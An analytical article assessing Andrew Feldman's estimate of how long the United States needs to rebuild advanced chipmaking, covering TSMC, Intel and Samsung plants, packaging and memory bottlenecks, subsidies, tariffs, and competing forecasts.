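Advanced packaging, which joins finished chips and memory into one unit, accounts for much of the gap between capability and independence in American chipmaking. Ordinary packaging puts a single chip into a protective housing with contacts for a circuit board, but an AI processor needs far more connections to reach its memory.

Most AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant sets these stacks beside the processor chips on a thin layer of very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base that connects to the circuit board. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. The same method can join several processor chips into one. According to Cerebras, Nvidia's B200 has about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon. That is roughly twice the area a printing machine can expose at once, so Nvidia builds the B200 from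 two chips.

Suppose a new American fab runs the newest process and makes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 50 good chips. Every finished processor needs two of these chips and eight stacks of memory. The memory comes from South Korea, and a plant in Taiwan does the packaging.

| Step | Place | Normal monthly output | Output if shipments to and from Asia stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | United States | 500,000 | 500,000, until imported materials run out |
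| Memory stacks | South Korea | 2 million | None available |
| Packaging | Taiwan | 250,000 processors | None available |
| Finished processors | | 250,000 | 0 |

The United States can make leading-edge chips, and half a million leave the fab every month. But it still depends on Asia, because the chips must be packaged there before anyone can use them.

An American packaging line would only move the bottleneck to memory. If the line could package 50,000 processors a month, it would need 400,000 memory stacks a month, so a stockpile of 400,000 would last one month. The step with the least capacity limits the output of the whole chain, so spending on any other step doesn't increase it.

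Cerebras does nearly the reverse of this example, because it buys its wafers from TSMC and packages them itself in Sunnyvale. Feldman was presumably referring to the work in Sunnyvale when he told Investment Reports (2025), "We manufacture in the U.S.," which is true of the company's machines but not of the chips inside them.

### Whether it has to take so long

Feldman's forecast rests on four claims: suppliers return slowly, policy changes before factories are finished, local rules delay construction, and expertise takes years to rebuild. He stated the first three openly and implied the fourth when he said the United States must collaborate with "those that have the expertise".

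Suppliers have good reason to locate near large fabs, which buy chemicals, gases and spare parts every day. American officials counted on suppliers to follow when they gave most of their support to the big fabs. But Dan Kim, who worked on the subsidy programme, recalls in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that Taiwanese suppliers welcomed the new fabs but told him to "come back when there is a third fab". Until then, exporting from Taiwan made more sense for them.

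Suppliers follow only once there is enough business, which fits Feldman's range fairly well. If companies start from nothing and begin one fab every three years, and each takes five or six years to build, the third opens in year 11 or 12. Suppliers that waited for it still have to build their own plants. If companies begin all three fabs at once, all three open in year five or six. The wait therefore depends heavily on how many fabs companies build at the same time.

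Governments could also pay suppliers to come early, but that would be expensive. Kim estimates that materials makers would have needed about 40% of their costs covered, instead of a top-up of 5% to 15%. For a $1 billion materials plant, that is $400 million rather than $50 million to $150 million.

Inconsistent policy is more of a threat to the long succession of fabs that Feldman wants than to the plants already under construction. A company that has spent $20 billion on a half-built fab will usually want to finish it, whoever is president, but it can decide not to start another if it doubts that the subsidies or tariffs will last.

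Feldman's proposal most directly addresses local rules. According to TechPowerUp, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company hired experts to deal with local government in Arizona and "ended up establishing 18,000 rules, which cost us $35 million". That is about 0.1% of the price of a $35 billion fab. Delay costs far more, because if investors expect a 10% annual return, holding up a nearly complete fab of that price for a year costs them about $3.5 billion.

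Wei's wording also suggests that part of the problem was a lack of rules suited to a modern fab, and adopting Taiwan's standards would help with that. But states, counties and cities make many of these rules, so the federal government would need their agreement or a law that overrides state and local rules. Federal environmental and safety law would still apply.

Even with a generous exemption, the wait would be long. If it cut two years from each project in the example above, the third fab would open in year 9 or 10 instead of 11 or 12. The exemption would also take away residents' say over a plant that uses large amounts of water and hazardous chemicals. Huxiu reports that, for data centres, Feldman blamed the industry's secrecy for local opposition and thought most communities would accept a project if the builders were open about it and paid for the infrastructure. He did not explain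 why chip factories should bypass local consent instead.

Expertise is the part of chipmaking that money speeds up least. Making a leading-edge chip takes roughly a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, only about 37% of chips survive them all, compared with about 90% if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time. Engineers make much of that improvement by running a factory and tracing its faults, which nobody can fully learn from a manual. Contrary Research cites a warning from Andy Grove, who once ran Intel, that a country that sends production abroad breaks a "chain of experience". A student who starts a four-year degree now, adds a five-year doctorate and then spends three years in a fab will be fully useful in 2038.

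A country does not have to wait for that student, though, because a company can send experienced staff from abroad. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, once called American fabs "an exercise in futility". But SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs a Success* reports that he also said the company was far better prepared for Arizona than it had been for WaferTech, its earlier American plant. TSMC can send only as many people as it can spare while it is also expanding in Taiwan.

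The independent AI researcher Patrick Dugan doubts that the newest manufacturing process matters so much. 何 (2026), in *美國最快AI晶片仍靠台灣製造 Cerebras崛起凸顯全球半導體現實*, reports his view that the bottleneck for AI may be how fast data moves and how engineers design the system, so America could build its own AI chips by designing them differently. The Cerebras chip is a partial example because its design avoids slow memory and it uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is no longer the most advanced. But 5-nanometre production is still far beyond most American foundries, so even with clever design they would need to improve, though by less.

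### A buyer that depends on TSMC

Feldman has a business interest in helping TSMC, because Cerebras can carry out its planned tenfold increase in manufacturing only if TSMC supplies enough wafers.

On *Odd Lots*, Feldman made this dependence sound manageable, saying that TSMC had supplied as many wafers as Cerebras needed and that his company avoids the industry's three worst shortages, in HBM, CoWoS packaging and TSMC's 3-nanometre production. On 20VC, however, he named TSMC's factory space as the tightest part of the chip supply chain, ahead of memory, according to Podcast Digest's *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman on the Future of Data Centres* (2026). The two remarks are consistent if he meant only Cerebras in the first and the whole industry in the second. But a shortage at TSMC's other factories could affect Cerebras, for instance if customers who cannot get 3-nanometre chips settle for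 5-nanometre ones.

Cerebras would also find it unusually hard to change foundries. *Cerebras Couldn't Exist Without TSMC*, a newsletter from the investment firm Good AI Capital, describes how the chip begins as 84 separate circuits on one wafer. Extra printing steps then lay more than a million wires across the gaps where a saw would normally cut. The finished wafer sits in a custom frame that feeds 23 kilowatts into its face while water cools the back. The newsletter argues that Cerebras and TSMC developed this process together and that none of it transfers to Samsung or Intel.

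"None" is probably too strong, and the firm uses the listing to advertise its own investment strategy. Cerebras designed the frame, cooling and software itself and could take them elsewhere. The wiring between circuits is harder to move because it depends on how a particular foundry prints its wafers. Feldman said the first chip took five years and about $500 million. What Cerebras has learned since would help at a second foundry, but switching would still take years.

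This gives Feldman a reason to make the American problem sound large, which could have raised his estimate. The longer the wait seems, the stronger the case for government help, and Cerebras would gain from extra capacity at TSMC. But he also had a reason to keep the estimate low, because he gave it on the day Cerebras listed, when a long forecast reminded investors that the company might rely on Taiwan until 2036 or later. That makes the estimate somewhat easier to believe, though the reminder did little harm to Cerebras in particular because Nvidia and AMD also rely on TSMC.

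His interest is clearer in the remedy he proposed. He blamed American politics and building codes for the slow progress and found no fault with TSMC, which he called "the greatest manufacturing company on earth". Yet TSMC has its own reasons to keep its newest processes in Taiwan, where its most experienced engineers work and the government wants those processes to stay. He also proposed the exemption for TSMC, although Intel and Samsung build fabs under the same kinds of local rules. Intel's and Samsung's plants would do little for Cerebras in the near future.

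An American TSMC plant could help Cerebras more than Nvidia, because Cerebras needs no HBM or CoWoS and already packages its wafers in California. If TSMC could run the special wiring steps in Arizona, the main stages of production would all be in the United States, even if the country had not matched Taiwan's newest process.

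## How far American chip factories have come

American factories already make advanced chips in volume, and since 2020 a new plant that kept to its plan has taken about four and a half years from announcement to output. Neither fact supports Feldman's May 2026 estimate of 10 to 15 years (2036 to 2041) as the wait for the ability to make advanced chips, but the estimate could still hold for the harder goals of timing, share and independence.

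### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC names its processes with a number that falls from one generation to the next. N5 and its improved version N4 belong to one generation, followed by N3 and then N2. A16 builds on N2, and A14 is the next full generation after N2.

In May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona that would make 20,000 wafers a month on its 5-nanometre process from 2024. Construction began in April 2021. In 2023 the company postponed production to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, but production began in the last quarter of 2024, about when TSMC had first promised, using the N4 process. The plant is probably running near full capacity at about 24,000 wafers a month, according to Construction Owners' *TSMC expands Arizona footprint with new land purchase*. Apple, the largest customer, is getting 100 million chips a year from the plant, according to AppleInsider's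 *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). At roughly 500 phone-sized chips per wafer, that is about 70% of the output.

TSMC has since expanded the plan several times. On 4 December 2026 it broke ground on a fifth plant. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the official dates for most of the site, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports when the machines should arrive.

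| Plant | Process | Stage in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Under construction, machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade (target) |
| Fourth | 2-nanometre class or newer | Site preparation in July | No date |
| Fifth | Not announced | Groundbreaking in December | No date |
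| First packaging plant | – | Early construction | No date |

TSMC also plans a sixth chip plant, a second packaging plant and a research centre. In July 2026 it added $100 billion for further expansion, which brought the total to $265 billion. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December ceremony, but the company told Reuters that the figure had not changed.

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei confirmed that the "four or more" plants to be funded by the July money included both chip plants and packaging plants. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) therefore overstates the plan in describing the money as paying for at least four more 2-nanometre plants. Wei declined to give a schedule, saying it would depend on the market.

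### Intel and Samsung

Intel announced two new Arizona plants in March 2021 and broke ground that September. The first makes chips on 18A, Intel's most advanced process. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* reports that 18A went into mass production there shortly before mid-October 2025. That month, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said enough of the chips worked to supply customers but too few for a normal profit margin.

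Intel's site in Ohio has gone much worse. The company announced it in January 2022 and hoped to start production in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the opening of the first plant to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match spending to demand.

Samsung announced a $17 billion plant in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production in the second half of 2024. It slowed the project when it lacked customers. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips to be made there, and Samsung then aimed to begin operating the plant in 2026.

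### From one plant to an industry

| Project | Announced | First volume output | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona plant | May 2020 | Late 2024 | 4.5 |
| Intel, 18A plant in Arizona | March 2021 | Late 2025 | 4.6 |
| TSMC, second Arizona plant | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | 4.7 |
| TSMC, third Arizona plant | April 2024 | 2028 to 2030 (estimate) | 4 to 6 |
| Samsung, Texas | November 2021 | 2026 at the earliest | About 5 |
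| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | 2030 or 2031 (plan of February 2025) | 8 to 9 |

Machines began arriving at TSMC's second plant in the last quarter of 2026, and production should follow nine months to a year later. If the third plant takes as long to go from receiving machines to production, its first chips would come in the middle of 2028 or shortly after. However, its 2-nanometre chips are harder to make, and TSMC has promised production only by the end of the decade.

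Five of the six projects fall within or below Feldman's building time of five or six years, and Intel's Ohio site exceeds it. The delays in Ohio and Texas had more to do with customers than with construction. In Arizona, TSMC brought its second plant forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American clients had asked it to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

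An industry takes longer to build than a single plant because its plants do not all start at once. TSMC's first plant produced chips 4.5 years after the first announcement in May 2020. The second should follow about 7 years after the announcement, and the third after 8 to 10. Taiwanese suppliers were waiting for the third plant. If they waited until it opened and then needed two or three years to build their own plants, they would be ready 10 to 13 years after the announcement.

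That is close to Feldman's range, but counted from 2020. A working cluster of factories and suppliers would therefore exist between 2030 and 2033, at least three years before the earliest date his estimate implies. His estimate is about right for the whole job but too long for the work that remains, unless demand for AI chips falls and the later plants are delayed as the Ohio project was.

TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide in 2026, and 张's *台积电法说会* mentions forecasts of up to $90 billion for 2027. If a third of each year's budget went to Arizona, spending $265 billion there would take about 13 years at the 2026 rate or 9 at the higher one, though money TSMC has already spent would shorten both estimates. The full plan could therefore run into the second half of the 2030s, even if the first suppliers arrive much earlier.

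### Whether America can make leading-edge chips

Intel caught up in late 2025, if catching up means having a factory that makes leading-edge chips in volume. TSMC began volume production of N2 in Taiwan in the same quarter, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Intel's 18A process may be less advanced than its date suggests. Wei argued in 2023 that an improved version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process would perform about as well as 18A. He was talking about a competitor, and 18A has features that TSMC's 3-nanometre chips lack, including power wiring on the back of the chip. But even if he was right, Intel was making chips in America that were one generation behind the most advanced.

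TSMC's Arizona plant makes older chips well. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* describes its yields, the share of chips that work, as comparable to those in Taiwan. The city has reason to praise the project, but Apple probably wouldn't order 100 million chips a year from a plant with poor yields. This gives some support to the part of Feldman's argument that rests on expertise, because TSMC transferred a mature process to a new workforce within a few years, with help from Taiwanese engineers.

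Fifteen years is far too long for this meaning.

### Whether America can match Taiwan's dates

TSMC's American plants start each process years after its Taiwanese ones:

| Generation | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 and N4 | 2020 | Late 2024 | About 4.5 years |
| N3 | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | Nearly 5 years |
| N2 | Late 2025 | 2028 to 2030 (estimate) | 3 to 5 years |
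| A14 | 2028 (target) | No date | – |

The lag for N4 alone is shorter, at a little over two years, because TSMC introduced that version in 2022. The lag has not clearly begun to shrink, and it will shrink for N2 only if the third plant opens well before TSMC's official deadline.

The lag affects customers such as AMD, which already sells its sixth generation of server processors, made on N2. GeekRadar reports that AMD plans to make the same generation in Phoenix once a 2-nanometre line is running there, by which time the design will be at least two years old. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as expecting the company to be among the first to use A14 in Arizona. If the fifth plant runs A14 and takes as long to start after groundbreaking as the first did, about three and a half years, it would start in mid-2030,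 roughly two years after Taiwan.

Taiwan's government also wants TSMC's foreign plants to lag behind those in Taiwan. Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported that the government was planning tighter controls on exporting advanced processes. Officials have since described a rule called N-2, which requires the foreign plants to stay two generations behind. N3 was one full generation behind N2 in 2026, so producing it in Arizona in 2027 satisfies the rule only if officials count A16 as a separate generation or include processes still in development.

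Fifteen years is too short for TSMC's plants because neither the company nor Taiwan's government intends the dates to match, and more construction would not change that.

Intel is under no such rule. In *What will computer chips look like in 2045?* (Patel, 2026), an Intel manager said that the company's next process, 14A, had been in development for more than three years by October 2026 and was two or three years from release. That points to 2028 or 2029, and TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028. If Intel keeps to its dates and its process is as good as TSMC's, an American factory will match Taiwan's timing within three years, but Intel has often missed such dates. The same manager said that making a chip takes about 2,000 steps, twice the number in the earlier example. At 99.9% success per step, only 14% of chips would survive. For this route, 15 years looks too long, but the outcome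 depends on Intel alone.

### How large a share America makes

The American share of all chip fabrication fell from 37% in 1990 to 8% in 2024, according to Yung and Harrison's *Chips for America* (2025). They put Taiwan's share of fabrication for the most advanced chips at close to 92%.

Under the strict definition of leading edge, TSMC's Arizona plant contributes nothing today, because N4 is two generations old. Intel's 18A would be the whole American share, and Intel does not publish its output. A looser definition, covering every process from 5 nanometres down, allows a rough estimate. These processes brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $28 billion if wafers made up 87% of its total revenue of $46.7 billion. At an assumed $20,000 each, Arizona's 72,000 wafers a quarter would be worth about $1.4 billion, or 5% of TSMC's output from these processes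 by value. Intel's factories would raise the American share of world output, perhaps to near 10%.

Official and industry projections for the early 2030s are much higher:

| Source | Projection | Method |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2024 | About 20% of leading-edge processors and similar chips by 2030 | A target that rested on the plants the department expected to subsidise |
| Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, 2024 | 28% of capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032 | Adding up existing and announced plants by country |
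| TSMC, 2025 | About 30% of its own capacity for N2 and newer | Its building plan once complete, with no date |

The 28% figure measures what factories could make, and it assumes that announced plants open. Intel's Ohio site, one of those plants, has been delayed by years, but TSMC's commitment, then $65 billion, has since quadrupled. The category is also generous because it includes 7-nanometre chips, a technology that will be 14 years old by 2032.

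TSMC's 30% covers only its own newest processes. If the company makes nine-tenths of the world's leading-edge chips, 30% of its leading-edge capacity would be about 27% of the world's, before counting Intel and Samsung. On the January 2026 earnings call, management again promised to put a significant proportion of 2-nanometre capacity in America but said Taiwan would remain the main base, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

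A 30% share looks ambitious given the company's building plans. Wei said in October 2026 that it would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. At least one of the foreign plants is in Japan, so America would get at most about a quarter of the total. Plants differ in size, but America would not reach 30% with a quarter of the new plants unless later rounds of building favoured it.

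A shortage of chipmaking machines makes this harder. Intel's chief technology officer told Patel that Intel could at most double its leading-edge wafer production with the machines that exist in the world today. Patel contrasts this with AI computing power, which has grown about threefold a year for a decade. TSMC and Samsung buy from the same toolmakers as Intel.

Suppose the whole industry faces that limit. The world makes 100 units of leading-edge chips, 10 of them in America, and can add only 100 more.

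| American share of the new total of 200 | Units America must make | Part of the 100 new units that must go to America |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 30% |
| 28% | 56 | 46% |
| 50% | 100 | 90% |

Money alone cannot raise America's share under such a limit, because each machine sent to Arizona is one fewer for Taiwan or South Korea. Toolmakers are expanding, so the limit will ease slowly. An analyst on TSMC's July call mentioned that the Dutch toolmaker ASML had just announced more capacity for 2028. TSMC's finance chief said on the same call that he foresaw no bottlenecks for the company's plans. By October he called the supply of machines tight, but said TSMC had prepared early with its suppliers. If TSMC, the largest buyer, gets its machines first, the shortage will hurt Intel and Samsung more, and those two would have to lift America's share above what TSMC plans.

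American factories therefore look likely to reach a share of about 20% in the first half of the 2030s, which is somewhat later than the Commerce Department hoped but sooner than 15 years from now. Feldman's estimate of 10 years looks about right for a share close to 30%. Reaching half the world's output would take several more rounds of investment on the scale of TSMC's, and even 15 years may be too short for that.

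### How much America still needs from Asia

In October 2025, Nvidia celebrated its first Arizona-made wafer for the Blackwell AI chip, but it still had to send such wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

Several companies are working to close that gap. TSMC started early construction of its first American packaging plant in 2026 but has not announced which chips the plant will handle. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on its own plant in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. When an analyst asked Wei about EMIB-T, Intel's rival to CoWoS, he welcomed the alternative and said that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. A customer could in principle have TSMC make its chips in Arizona and Intel package them in New Mexico.

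Memory production will take longer. SK Hynix of South Korea, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), planned to open a plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028, but the plant would stack and package memory chips made in Korea. Micron, the only large American memory maker, expected the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. It would then still need to use them to make HBM in large quantities.

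If these dates hold, some AI processors could pass through every main stage of production in the United States by about 2030. Most would still go through Asia, and the American factories would still import many of their chemicals and spare parts. To keep a large part of the industry running without Asia, the United States would need the suppliers who are waiting for the third plant, and those suppliers would need time to grow. Ten to 15 years from 2026 is about right for that. Independence from all foreign suppliers would take longer, since nobody in America has begun to replace ASML's machines.

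### What policy does to the timetable

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of building and equipping them. TSMC and Intel had already broken ground in Arizona, although TSMC's 2020 announcement mentioned a commitment of federal support. The act did more for later plants. In April 2024, Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Arizona and U.S. Department of Commerce Announce Up To $6.6 Billion* (2024) announced a grant of that size together with TSMC's plan for a third plant.

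That grant was about 10% of TSMC's $65 billion commitment at the time and is 2.5% of its current commitment. The tax credit is worth far more. Congress raised it to 35% in July 2025, which comes to about $12 billion on a $35 billion plant if all the spending qualifies. The law at the time required companies to start construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth plant 27 days before that deadline, and the credit may well have influenced the date. Such a deadline speeds up groundbreakings but does less to speed up openings, because a company can start a site and then work slowly.

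Federal officials have also helped with permits. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025) reports that TSMC started building its third plant in April 2025, rather than later that year, after talks with the government about faster approval. This saved months, which suggests that Feldman's proposed exemption from local rules would save less than the two years assumed in the earlier example.

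In August 2025 the US government took a stake of nearly 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Washington had already awarded Intel most of this money under the 2022 act and a military programme, so the deal added little to what Intel could build. The deal also lets the government buy another 5% cheaply if Intel ever gives up majority ownership of its factories. This makes Intel less likely to sell them, which helps keep the only American company that could match Taiwan's timetable making chips.

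Under the trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in America, and their government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. A Taiwanese company building an American plant can import 2.5 times the plant's planned output free of the special tariffs on chips. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company whose plant will make 100,000 wafers a year can thus import 250,000 during construction. Afterwards it can import 150,000 and make 100,000 in America, so its tariff-free supply stays at 250,000, with 40% made in America.

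Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the same figure in January 2026, when he said he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. A few weeks later, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who had led the trade talks, called this impossible. If Lutnick meant by the end of the current presidential term in January 2029, the plants' opening dates support Cheng, because only TSMC's first two Arizona plants, and perhaps the third, will be running by then.

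Feldman's complaint that American policy changes with each president is only partly right. The government has moved from grants to tariffs and shareholdings, but TSMC announced its $12 billion plant in Trump's first term, raised the total to $65 billion under President Biden, and raised it again to $265 billion in Trump's second term. Support for TSMC's factories has lasted through two changes of administration, but not yet through a fall in demand for chips.

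### Other people's forecasts

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave the forecast closest to Feldman's. In November 2023 he said that the United States was 10 to 20 years away from independence in its chip supply chain. His forecast was explicitly about independence, and its range, 2033 to 2043, includes all of Feldman's. Huang knows the supply chain as well as any customer does, but he was also arguing at the time that Nvidia had to keep doing business in Asia, and a long forecast suited that argument.

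Wei's estimates are much shorter because they cover a single generation of technology. He told investors in July 2026 that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes "five to seven years", and that there are "no shortcuts". This estimate concerns capability and is for a company that already leads the industry, so a newcomer would need longer. Intel's 14A fits the range, with more than three years of development behind it and two or three to go. Money therefore cannot quickly change which companies lead. A company that decided in 2026 to build a better process than A14 would have it between 2031 and 2033, when TSMC will probably have moved on to the next generation.

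Pat Gelsinger, who measures progress by the number of wafers America makes, no longer gives a target date. As head of Intel, he called for the United States to make 30% of the world's chips by 2030. In January 2026 he told Fox Business only that production had taken decades to settle in Asia and "doesn't come back quickly". He wanted Nvidia and AMD to commit to manufacturing in America, especially at Intel. His change of tone is informative because his earlier target covered all chips, including older kinds that few companies have a reason to bring back.

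Yung and Harrison doubt that relying on TSMC's expertise can ever be enough. They compare starting a new company, relying on TSMC and building on an existing manufacturer as ways for America to get its own TSMC, and conclude that only Intel is a realistic basis. Their concern is who controls the technology, and even a very large TSMC site in Arizona would leave the country dependent on decisions made in Taiwan. TSMC's recent behaviour partly supports their view. In October 2026 Wei said that the company was considering a site in Texas and was in talks about using capacity at Elon Musk's planned Terafab chip plant, but insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory it used.
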